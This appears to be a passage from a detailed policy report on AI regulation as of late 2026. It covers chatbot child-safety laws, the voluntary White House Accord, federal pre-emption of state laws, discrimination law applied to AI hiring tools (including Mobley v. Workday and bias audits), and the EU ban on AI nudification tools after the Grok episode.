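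The operator can't offer the chatbot without a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which must include referring users at risk to a crisis service. It must publish the protocol. If a reasonable person might think the chatbot was human, the operator must make clear that it isn't. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind the user at least every three hours that it is not human and suggest taking a break, and the operator must take reasonable measures to prevent sexually explicit images. From July 2027, the operator must also report each year how often it referred users to crisis services.

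Anyone injured by a violation can sue for $1,000 per violation or their actual losses, whichever is higher. SB 53 gives the public no such right.

These duties are far easier to test than a framework on catastrophic risk. An inspector can open an account as a 14-year-old, chat for three hours and see whether the reminder appears. It is harder to establish whether the reminder helps a lonely teenager. The word "knows" is also a weakness, because an operator that never asks about age may not know which users are minors. Another California law, AB 1043, should narrow this gap from January 2027. It requires operating systems to pass a user's age bracket to apps, and a developer whose app receives this information is treated as knowing it.

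Since November 2025, New York has required self-harm protocols and reminders every three hours for users of all ages. Washington State passed a similar law in 2026, which takes effect in January 2027. It requires hourly reminders for minors and limits techniques that keep them talking, such as discouraging them from taking a break. Legislators find it easier to prescribe a design when they can name the harm and a feature that might prevent it. Nobody has a comparable feature to prescribe for a model that might help someone attack a power grid.

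### The White House Accord

The federal government has relied on voluntary promises. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation examine new models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). An executive order of 2 June led to a voluntary framework for federal review of frontier models, but the administration kept the framework confidential. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the President in September to publish it.

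On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (for its AI business, xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI in general. They promised internal controls over what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, staff with enough authority to stop models hacking into other systems, independent audits and oversight by a board committee. The Accord had no dates. The companies agreed on some in December, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

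| Deadline | Commitment by each company |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a team of its own to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Make public a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of the board to check compliance |

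As Stan points out, the Accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could meet the December deadlines by signing a contract, setting up a team and issuing a press release. Each company sets its own January standards, as under SB 53, but the Accord has no penalty for breaching them. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", and Duball reports that the White House announced no way of enforcing it. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described it as a start. The White House was considering whether to give the Accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

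### How a voluntary promise could become enforceable

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices under Section 5 of the FTC Act. It has to show that a company made a claim or omitted information, that this was likely to mislead customers acting reasonably, and that the claim or omission was material, meaning likely to affect their decisions. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. The FTC has long used this power against companies that break the promises in their own privacy policies.

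If a company told customers in February 2027 that an independent auditor checks every model before release, when the auditor had only read its policies, it would be making a false factual claim that a bank choosing an AI agent might well rely on. Missing a deadline agreed with the White House is a weaker case of deception, because the company made that promise to the government and it concerned the future. A promise to have "minimum internal standards" is weaker still, since almost any document would satisfy it. Customers can't have been misled by the confidential review framework, because they have never seen it.

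Even a successful FTC case usually leads first to an order, not a fine. In the best-known example, Facebook accepted an order in 2012 over broken privacy promises and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it. The FTC must also be willing to bring a case. When Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA, but not the FTC.

State attorneys general can already sue over deceptive safety claims. California's suit against OpenAI alleges that public assurances about safe testing were deceptive, and the Unfair Competition Law doesn't require the state to prove that any particular customer relied on them. Investors can also sue a listed company that misleads them about its safety controls, if the share price later falls because the truth comes out.

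SB 53 is probably the most direct way to make Accord commitments legally binding. If a company writes them into its published framework, it has a legal duty in California to comply with them. A company that wants to keep the Accord voluntary therefore has a reason to leave it out of the framework, and California could reasonably ask a company that does so to explain why.

### Federal pre-emption

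The Trump administration wants to replace state AI laws with a light national standard. It argues that developers sell the same model everywhere, so 50 sets of rules would slow them down, and the strictest state would in effect regulate the whole country. Congress can override, or pre-empt, state law, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

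Trump then issued an executive order on 11 December 2025 directing federal agencies to challenge state laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national standard", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order relied mainly on Department of Justice lawsuits and the threat of withholding federal broadband money. It did not repeal any state laws. Under the Constitution, state law gives way to federal statutes and to regulations that a statute authorises, and a President's instruction to his own officials is neither. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, makes this argument in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

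Without a statute, the Department of Justice has to find a constitutional objection to each law. It could argue that SB 53 burdens interstate commerce, but the Supreme Court made that harder in 2023, when it let California ban the sale of pork from cruelly confined pigs wherever the pigs were raised. SB 53 also treats Californian and outside companies alike. A free speech argument looks more promising. In 2024 a federal appeal court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and moderate hate speech. A judge could treat the catastrophic risk framework required by SB 53 as similar compelled speech, or as an ordinary disclosure about a dangerous product, which the state has more freedom to require. The department's main court case so far has been over Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination.

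In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress pass a statute to stop states from regulating the development of AI, or from penalising developers for other people's unlawful use of their models. States would keep general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety. Such a statute would probably preempt SB 53 and the RAISE Act. SB 243 would be more likely to survive, at least as far as it protects children, and so would the kind of consumer-protection claim that California has brought against OpenAI.

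Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft bill in June. It would suspend state laws on AI development for three years and require audits of the leading laboratories twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). This is a more serious offer than a moratorium alone, because the audits would be more frequent than those in Illinois. House Democrats, unions and consumer groups rejected the draft within hours. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

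California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has warned against giving Congress exclusive authority when it has been deadlocked on both AI and data protection (The Star's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026). The complaint about 50 sets of rules is also weak for frontier safety. Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the three state laws are similar enough to amount to a national standard in practice, and a developer can meet both incident deadlines by reporting within 72 hours. The complaint is stronger for chatbots, because one state requires reminders every hour and another every three hours.

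By early December 2026 Congress had not passed a statute pre-empting state AI laws, so SB 53 remained in force and the RAISE Act was due to start on time. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the Democratic gains in November's midterm elections to leave the state laws in place, but thinks the gains could also lead to a federal standard.

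## Fairness and discrimination law

Legislators wrote discrimination law for people who make decisions about others, such as employers, lenders and landlords. A company that trains a language model usually makes no such decision. If it sells a bank access to its model, and the bank builds a tool to score loan applicants, the bank is responsible for who gets a loan. Discrimination law applies to the developer only if someone can connect the developer to the bank's decision. Legislators in Europe and Colorado passed AI laws that would have narrowed this gap, but have since postponed or weakened them.

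### Direct discrimination and disparate impact

Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, such as race, sex, age or disability. In the United States, where lawyers call it disparate treatment, the claimant has to prove intent, and showing that a company knew its practice would hurt a group isn't enough. EU law doesn't require intent, so an employer that rejects a woman because she is pregnant discriminates directly on grounds of sex, whatever its motive.

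Neither American nor EU law requires intent for disparate impact, which EU law calls indirect discrimination. A model that marks down job applicants for gaps in their employment history will probably reject more mothers than fathers, even if it never considers sex. Under American employment law, a claimant has to identify the practice and show that it caused a significant disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary for the business. Even if the employer proves this, the claimant can win by showing that it refused to adopt a less discriminatory alternative. In the EU, the employer has to show that the practice is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim.

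Most complaints about AI concern disparate impact, because few developers set out to discriminate and a model can infer a lot from a CV without being told the applicant's race. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement the lowest priority. The order didn't change the statutes, so rejected applicants can still sue, but they have to pay for their own lawyers and statisticians.

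### The four-fifths rule

American regulators have used a rough numerical test for disparate impact since 1978. They divide the selection rate of the less successful group by that of the most successful group, and treat a result below four-fifths, or 0.80, as evidence of adverse impact. If a model shortlists 60 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, the ratio is 0.42 ÷ 0.60 = 0.70, so the model fails, though it would have passed if it had shortlisted 48 women.

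A hiring tool that fails the four-fifths rule can still be lawful if the employer justifies it, and a tool that passes can still be unlawful. For example, if an employer accepts 98% of men and 80% of women at the first stage, the ratio is 0.82, which is above the 0.8 threshold, even though the employer rejects women at ten times the rate of men. The rule also doesn't account for sample size, so a small employer can fail by chance.

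Since 2023, New York City has required employers and employment agencies that use automated hiring tools to commission an independent audit and publish the tools' impact ratios, which compare outcomes across sex, race and ethnicity groups. The city sets no minimum ratio, and the duty does not apply to the tools' developers.

An employer whose hiring tool disadvantages women has to change what the tool measures, for instance by telling it to ignore employment gaps. The employer can't add points to women's scores, because a 1991 amendment to federal law prohibits adjusting employment test scores by race, sex or religion.

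### Equal selection against equal accuracy

A developer might aim instead for a tool that makes mistakes at the same rate for each group. This usually conflicts with equal selection rates. Suppose 60 of 100 male applicants and 40 of 100 female applicants are suitable for a job, perhaps because the employer advertised it mainly where experienced men would see it. The tool correctly shortlists 80% of suitable applicants and wrongly shortlists 20% of unsuitable ones, whatever their sex. It therefore shortlists 56 men and 44 women.

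| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Suitable applicants | 60 | 40 |
| Suitable applicants on the shortlist | 48 | 32 |
| Unsuitable applicants on the shortlist | 8 | 12 |
| Total on the shortlist | 56 | 44 |

The ratio is 44 ÷ 56 = 0.79, so a tool with identical error rates fails the four-fifths rule.

To equalise selection, the employer could shortlist 50 men and 50 women. The shortlist might then include 44 suitable and 6 unsuitable men, and 35 suitable and 15 unsuitable women. The tool would overlook 27% of suitable men but only 12.5% of suitable women, and it would shortlist 15% of unsuitable men but 25% of unsuitable women.

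The conflict is general. Suppose a group's base rate, the share of its members who are suitable, is *b*, and the tool selects a share *t* of suitable people and a share *f* of unsuitable people. The group's selection rate is then *tb* + *f*(1 − *b*). If *t* and *f* are the same for two groups, their selection rates differ by (*t* − *f*)(*b*₁ − *b*₂), which in the example is 0.6 × 0.2, or 12 percentage points. The selection rates are equal only if the groups have the same base rate or if *t* equals *f*, in which case the tool is no better than a lottery.

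American disparate-impact law deals with the conflict by starting with selection rates and letting the employer explain them. This compromise is workable only if the measure of suitability is unbiased. If "suitable" means that past managers gave similar people good reviews, the figures of 60 and 40 in the table may reflect discrimination.

### How a claim can reach a developer

Rejected applicants and tenants have tried several ways of suing the company behind the software.

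| Route in American law | Whom it covers | How it has fared |
|---|---|---|
| Agent of an employer | A company to which employers hand over part of hiring | A judge allowed it at an early stage in Mobley v. Workday |
| Employment agency | A business that finds workers for employers, or jobs for workers | The same judge rejected it, because Mobley found the jobs himself |
| Aiding and abetting, under California law | Someone who knowingly helps an employer discriminate | The judge dismissed it in 2024, because Mobley hadn't shown that any employer discriminated |
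| Fair housing law | Anyone who makes housing unavailable on a prohibited ground, landlord or not | A judge let tenants sue SafeRent, a screening company, which settled for about $2.3 million in 2024 |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act | A company that compiles reports on people for employers | Applicants sued the hiring platform Eightfold AI in January 2026 |

The last route doesn't require proof of discrimination. According to CPA Practice Advisor's *AI Weeds Out Older and Minority Job Applicants, Lawsuit Against Workday Claims*, the applicants allege that Eightfold compiled credit reports on them and used the reports to rank them. All five routes are easier to use against a company that sells a screening product than against the developer of the language model inside it.

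### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment software and that every employer rejected him. One rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In February 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers.

In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California let Mobley's disparate-impact claims against Workday proceed. Federal discrimination statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agent. In her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Lin held that a company can be liable as an agent if employers delegate a traditional function to it, such as rejecting applicants, even if software does the rejecting. She dismissed the intentional-discrimination claims because Mobley hadn't alleged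 facts suggesting that Workday meant to discriminate.

Lin supported her reading with a hypothetical vendor that secretly designs a tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers who use it don't know this, so they don't intend to discriminate. If the vendor weren't covered, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.

She also gave examples of software makers who are not agents. If an employer sorts applicants by date of birth in a spreadsheet and rejects everyone over 40, neither the maker of the spreadsheet program nor the email provider that delivers the rejections has taken part in the decision.

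The developer of a general-purpose language model falls somewhere between the spreadsheet company and Workday. If a recruiter pastes 50 CVs into a chatbot and asks for the best five, the model takes part in choosing. But the recruiter hasn't really delegated hiring to the developer, which may not know about this use and may forbid it. A court would probably treat that developer more like the spreadsheet company. If the same developer sold a recruiting agent that rejected candidates on its own, it would be in Workday's position.

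In May 2025 Lin let the age claims go ahead provisionally as a collective action, which other applicants over 40 could join. She treated Workday's use of AI recommendations to score, sort, rank or screen applicants as a single policy that they could challenge together. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the standard for provisional approval as a low bar.

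The 2026 rulings were mixed. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that Workday failed to have the California claims dismissed in June and failed to get an early appeal on the age claims in July. The age claims could still fail on appeal, because two federal appeal courts elsewhere have held that job applicants can't bring disparate-impact claims under the age discrimination statute. A judge also found that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's bias-testing data, so the company doesn't have to hand it over. That ruling encourages companies to test for bias without fear that the results will be used against them, but it also encourages them to run every test through their lawyers, which leaves applicants to prove a disparity without the best evidence of it.

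On 14 September 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to certify nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of these people. It also says that two different companies built the three disputed features, that each customer configures them separately, and that applicants report the same results from the 112 employers that switched a feature on as from nearly 500 that didn't. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

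The comparison between employers may be Workday's best point, but it relies on what applicants remember, and the employers may differ in many other ways. A better study would compare similar applicants with and without the feature. The plaintiffs' expert couldn't analyse age because the data Workday handed over doesn't include it.

Workday also argues that recruiters make the decisions, but that defence is weaker if recruiters tend to follow the software. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people chose between candidates for 16 occupations. Without AI recommendations, or with unbiased ones, they chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When a simulated AI favoured one race, they favoured the same race in up to 90% of cases. Professional recruiters with a real vacancy might be more careful, but assuming so would be risky.

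### Audits of language models in hiring

Nobody has yet proved in court that Workday's tools discriminate. Researchers can test language models more directly by giving a model the same CV under different names.

*Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested how five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored about 361,000 CVs for entry-level jobs. The study assigned names to the CVs at random, so any consistent difference in scores had to come from the names. The models scored women higher than men with comparable qualifications, and scored Black men lower. If an employer hired everyone above a set score, these differences would change a candidate's chances of being hired by roughly one to three percentage points.

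A model that selects 50% of one group and 47% of another easily passes the four-fifths rule, with a ratio of 0.94, but this three-point gap can still affect many people. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs in Mobley, citing a Workday witness, say employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software in 2024. A three-point gap in even 1% of those applications would change about 107,000 results.

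Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found larger gaps in the other direction for race. In simple tests, telling a model not to discriminate worked well. They then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, and every model they tested favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. A 12-point gap between selection rates of 50% and 38%, for example, gives a ratio of 0.76, which fails the four-fifths rule.

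Discrimination law protects white men too, so both studies describe a possible legal problem. They also show that a developer can't rule out bias by testing its model once with a generic prompt, because an employer's wording can introduce it. The models in both studies are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

Karvonen and Marks reduced the gaps by identifying the patterns of activity in the model that correspond to race and sex, and neutralising them while it was running. The gaps fell to below 2.5 percentage points, and usually below one, with little loss of performance. Only someone with access to a model's internal workings can apply this remedy, which is a good argument for giving the developer some of the responsibility.

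### Article 10 of the AI Act

Article 10 of the EU AI Act would impose a design duty of this kind, but on the provider of a high-risk system. Its requirements concern the data used to train, validate and test the system. The provider has to:

- record where the data came from, how people labelled and cleaned it, and what it is supposed to measure
- examine it for biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to unlawful discrimination
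- take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and reduce those biases
- identify gaps in the data and how to fill them.

The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's purpose. They must also suit the place where people will use the system. Before selling a CV-screening tool in Portugal, a company that trained it mostly on Dutch applicants would have to consider whether it misjudges Portuguese qualifications. Article 10 has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule, so there is no numerical threshold for "sufficiently representative".

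Checking a tool for ethnic bias usually requires data on ethnicity, but the GDPR generally prohibits using such data, or data on religion, health or sexual orientation, without a special justification. The AI Act allows providers to use this data to detect and correct bias if they strictly need it and synthetic or anonymous data wouldn't be enough. They must also restrict access to the data, not share it with other companies, record why they needed it and delete it after correcting the bias. Sex and age aren't in the GDPR's sensitive categories, so providers can test for sex and age bias under the ordinary rules. The July 2026 amendment extended the permission to deployers and to providers of AI systems and models it hadn't covered before.

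That amendment also postponed Article 10. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the areas the Act lists, such as hiring, credit and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Until then, the provider of an AI tool has no duty under Article 10 to examine the tool's data, although an employer in the EU that discriminates with the tool is still liable under the equality directives.

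Very little of this binds the developer of a general-purpose model, even after 2027. The developer must describe in its technical documentation any methods it used to detect identifiable biases, but it has no duty to reduce those biases. The law permits the use of sensitive data but doesn't require it, and the Code of Practice lets a company conclude that discrimination isn't a systemic risk of its model.

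From December 2027, a start-up that builds a hiring tool by fine-tuning a large model on 5,000 CVs must examine its data for bias. It can check the CVs, but the bias may come from the trillions of words used to train the original model, which it has never seen. The Act requires its suppliers to give it the information it needs under a written agreement, which should help. But a small customer isn't in a strong position to negotiate that agreement, so it will probably have to rely on testing the finished tool.

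### Colorado's duty of reasonable care

Colorado went further than the EU in May 2024, when it enacted the first broad American statute on discrimination by AI. The act required developers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination", which covered unlawful differential treatment and impact. High-risk systems were those that played a substantial part in decisions on matters such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. A developer that complied with the act's rules on documentation and disclosure was presumed to have used reasonable care.

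The duty was due to start in February 2026, but legislators postponed it to 30 June. On 9 April Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued to stop it. According to Faegre Drinker's *OpenAI Trial, Colorado Litigation, and Other AI Developments* (2026), xAI argued that key terms were unconstitutionally vague, that Colorado was regulating development in other states, and that the law would restrict xAI's freedom of speech by forcing it to alter Grok's training.

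The Justice Department asked to join the case on 24 April, saying that the law required developers to build "discriminatory ideology" into their systems. Three days later a magistrate judge barred Colorado from enforcing the law until the court ruled on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. The order didn't decide whether the law was constitutional. Lowenstein Sandler notes that the state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, had confirmed he wouldn't enforce it that summer.

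xAI could argue that the act was vague because it didn't say how to measure discrimination. A developer whose tool had equal error rates but a selection ratio of 0.79 couldn't have been sure whether it had complied. Colorado would reply that "reasonable care" is the ordinary standard of negligence law, that the act covered only discrimination that was already unlawful, and that courts tolerate more vagueness in civil laws than in criminal ones. That reply is probably enough to save the statute. xAI's argument is much stronger as a criticism of the drafting, because a developer needs to know before release which disparity to test for.

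The strength of the free-speech argument depends on what the model is used for. In 2024 the Supreme Court said in Moody v. NetChoice that social media companies exercise editorial judgment protected by the First Amendment when they choose which posts to display. A developer can argue that it makes similar choices when it trains a chatbot to discuss history or politics. But a score that decides who gets an interview is part of a hiring decision. The Court said in 2006 that Congress can ban discrimination in hiring even though the ban forces an employer to take down a "White Applicants Only" sign. The Colorado act mainly covered decisions like hiring, so the argument was weak against most of it. The argument would have been stronger if the state had tried to punish xAI for what Grok says in ordinary conversation.

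The Justice Department also relied on the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. The act's definition of algorithmic discrimination excluded the use of AI to increase diversity or redress past discrimination, and this exemption was probably the most vulnerable part of the act. Colorado could answer that the main duty protected every race and both sexes. That wouldn't fully explain why a developer should be allowed to favour some groups for one purpose but not for others.

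### What replaced it

Colorado changed the law before the court had to resolve these arguments. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the Senate passed a replacement by 34 votes to 1 and the House by 57 to 6, and Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May 2026. The new law removes the duty of reasonable care.

| | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
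| Start date | 30 June 2026, after a postponement | 1 January 2027 |
| Developer's main duty | Use reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Give deployers documentation |
| If the developer learns that its system discriminates | Tell the attorney general and known deployers within 90 days | No duty to tell the attorney general |
| Enforcement | Attorney general | Attorney general, who must usually allow 60 days to fix a violation until 2030 |

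Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* requires a developer's documentation to cover a system's intended uses, known harmful uses, categories of training data, known limitations, and instructions for monitoring and human review. The documentation need only describe limitations the developer knows about, so a developer that never tests for bias has less to disclose.

Most general-purpose chatbots are outside the act. They are exempt if nobody markets, configures or intends them for decisions on matters such as jobs and loans, and if their terms of use prohibit using them for such decisions. A developer can meet the second condition by adding a sentence to its terms, whether or not customers obey it. The maker of a component is also exempt if someone builds it into a decision tool without the maker's actual knowledge.

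*Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes the new law as shifting attention from the technology to its results. That description is accurate for the people affected, who get an explanation of an adverse decision and a chance to ask for human review. The change looks more like a retreat for developers, who had to prevent discrimination under the old law and now have to describe their product.

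The act makes one useful change to liability by requiring courts to divide fault between developer and deployer when an AI tool contributes to discrimination that is already unlawful in Colorado. Suppose a court awards an applicant $100,000 and finds the developer of a CV-ranking tool 70% at fault for training it on biased ratings, and the employer 30% at fault for ignoring complaints. The developer's share is $70,000, and the act voids any contract clause that would pass that share on to the employer. But a developer is liable under this provision only if the employer used the tool as the developer intended, advertised or agreed.

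The new law's status was still unsettled in the autumn. Davis Wright Tremaine had warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that xAI's suit could delay the start date, and Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that the suit was continuing in October. Later that month, business groups asked the attorney general for more time to comply with his proposed rules, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The repeal has removed most of what xAI objected to, but xAI could still challenge the documentation duty as compelled speech, as a developer might challenge SB 53.

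Sequeira (2026) reports in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that a federal proposal in July singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, two months after the ban was repealed.

### The federal definition of bias

The federal government has its own rule on biased AI, which defines bias very differently. An executive order issued in July 2025 requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and serve as "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers should not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order's main example of an ideology is diversity, equity and inclusion. Guidance issued in December 2025 directed agencies to include these principles in their contracts.

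The order mainly covers a developer's deliberate choices, while disparate-impact law covers results, whatever the developer intended. If a model shortlists 60 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women because of a pattern in its training data, an employer using it must justify the disparity, but the developer hasn't encoded an ideology. If the developer then trains the model to favour women until the selection rates match, the developer may breach its federal contract, and the employer may be liable for direct discrimination. A neutral correction, such as removing employment gaps from the criteria, is the safest way to comply with both the order and discrimination law.

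The order binds only companies that sell language models to the federal government, and a buyer has more freedom than a regulator to specify what it wants. The Justice Department can therefore defend the order while attacking Colorado's law, although both put pressure on how developers train their models. In 2013, however, the Supreme Court held that the government couldn't use a funding condition to control what recipients said outside the funded programme. By the same reasoning, an agency can insist on a neutral model for its own staff but would struggle to dictate the version its supplier sells to everyone else.

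### Stereotypes that allocate nothing

Discrimination claims generally require a decision about someone, or at least a person who was treated worse. An image generator that draws every surgeon as a man and every cleaner as a woman may reinforce prejudice, but a woman who sees the pictures can't show that she lost an opportunity because of them. The four-fifths rule, which compares selection rates between groups, can't be applied either because there are no applicants. In the EU, the directive on equal treatment of men and women in goods and services expressly excludes the content of media and advertising.

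Words alone can sometimes breach discrimination law. In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice held that a Belgian company director discriminated directly by saying publicly that his firm wouldn't hire immigrants, even though no rejected applicant had come forward. American fair housing law prohibits advertisements that indicate a racial preference. Both rules concern statements connected to real jobs or homes, so an estate agent who publishes AI-generated adverts showing only white families might break the law, but the developer of the image generator probably wouldn't.

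Personal advice is a harder case. Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues (2025), in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, asked five language models what starting salary a job applicant should request, changing details such as the applicant's sex. In one example, OpenAI's o3 suggested $400,000 for a man and $280,000 for an equally qualified woman. The gaps were largest in law and medicine. A woman who follows that advice could lose far more than someone who sees a stereotyped picture, yet her employer may have done nothing wrong.

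If a chatbot tells a woman to ask for a lower salary than it would suggest to a man, she might have a claim in the EU, where a company that offers a service to the public can't give women a worse version of it because of their sex. The chatbot's advice arguably breaks this rule, and the exclusion for media content doesn't fit a private conversation very well. She would have more difficulty in the United States, because the main federal employment statutes cover employers and their agents, and the chatbot was advising her rather than acting for an employer.

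A general duty to avoid stereotypes would fill these gaps, but it would be hard to define. If a quarter of surgeons in a country are women, a careful developer could aim to show women in a quarter of its pictures of surgeons, or in half, or in whatever share each user prefers. Discrimination law doesn't help the developer choose, and under the federal neutrality order, deliberately aiming for half might count as bias.

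## Illegal, false and unmarked outputs

The AI Act has no general duty to build in safeguards against illegal output, so what a developer must prevent depends on the content. The rules are strictest for sexual images of children and of real people who haven't consented, and much looser for false statements. Lawful synthetic content mainly has to carry a mark that software can read. Copyright law separately limits the reproduction of protected works. American families have mostly treated chatbots' conversations about self-harm as a design defect.

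### The response to Grok

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking xAI's chatbot Grok to undress people in photographs. Grok often did so, including in some photographs of children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days.

Regulators reacted within weeks, mostly using laws written for other purposes. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. The British regulator Ofcom investigated X under the Online Safety Act, and the European Commission opened proceedings under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess the risks of major new features before launch. California's attorney general sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter. In February 2026 Ireland's Data Protection Commission opened an inquiry that covered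 data protection by design under Article 25 of the GDPR. By then xAI had restricted image generation on X to paying subscribers and announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes.

The British and EU platform laws applied because Grok was part of a large social network. A small company selling the same tool from its own website would have had far fewer duties under the Digital Services Act. The EU narrowed this gap by adding a ban to the AI Act. Khaleej Times' *European Union strikes deal to ban sexualised AI deepfakes* links the ban to the outrage over Grok.

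### What the EU ban expects of image tools

Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. Under the amendment, as published by the Future of Life Institute, a provider breaches the ban by selling a system intended for this purpose. A provider also breaches it by selling a general tool that lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards, if such output is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification.

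Suppose a company sells an app that shows shoppers how they would look in different clothes, and some users upload a photograph of a colleague and get back a nude picture of that person. The company isn't in breach if this is a freak result that nobody can repeat, but if ordinary users can do it regularly, the company must have safeguards that reliably prevent it and must correct the failures that people report.

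A recital lists possible safeguards from almost every stage of development, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, screening prompts and outputs, detecting abuse and acting on complaints. A provider doesn't necessarily need all of them. Its measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. The article itself sounds stricter, because it requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the output. If users make a million attempts, a filter that stops 99.9% of them still lets through 1,000 images, and the amendment gives no figure for what counts as reliable.

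The ban on intimate images doesn't cover cartoons, pictures of no identifiable person, or edits that expose no more of the person than the original did. The ban on child abuse material applies even if no child is identifiable. A business that uses an image tool for lawful work isn't in breach even if the tool's provider neglected its safeguards.

Image models with downloadable weights are the hardest case, because users can remove many safeguards with a little fine-tuning. The developer's liability may depend on whether that fine-tuning is a "significant technical modification", which the amendment doesn't define. The recital lets authorities consider how a developer released its system when they decide which corrections are reasonable. This is realistic once other people have copies, but it reduces the developer's burden after release. Authorities should therefore demand more of that developer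 before release, particularly in cleaning the training data, which is harder to undo than a filter.

The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* gives the maximum fine for a company that breaches the ban as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €1.4 billion, more than twice the maximum for breaching the safety duties for general-purpose models. National authorities and the AI Office enforce the ban. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027.

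Fines of that size will worry xAI or Google more than the anonymous owner of a website. On the second day of the ban, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU. For *Targeted and Ignored* (2026), Shultz, Heumann and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography, 46 of them women. Only eight of the 50 appeared in manipulated images that were still online. For 22 others, a page with their biography or portrait linked to tools for making such images.

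Shultz and colleagues want the ban to cover these "gateway" sites and the misuse of open-weight models, and want app stores, payment companies and web hosts to share responsibility. That would probably be more effective against the small sites than adding another duty on developers. The Commission has started by asking Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they keep nudification apps off their services.

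### When foreseen misuse becomes a crime

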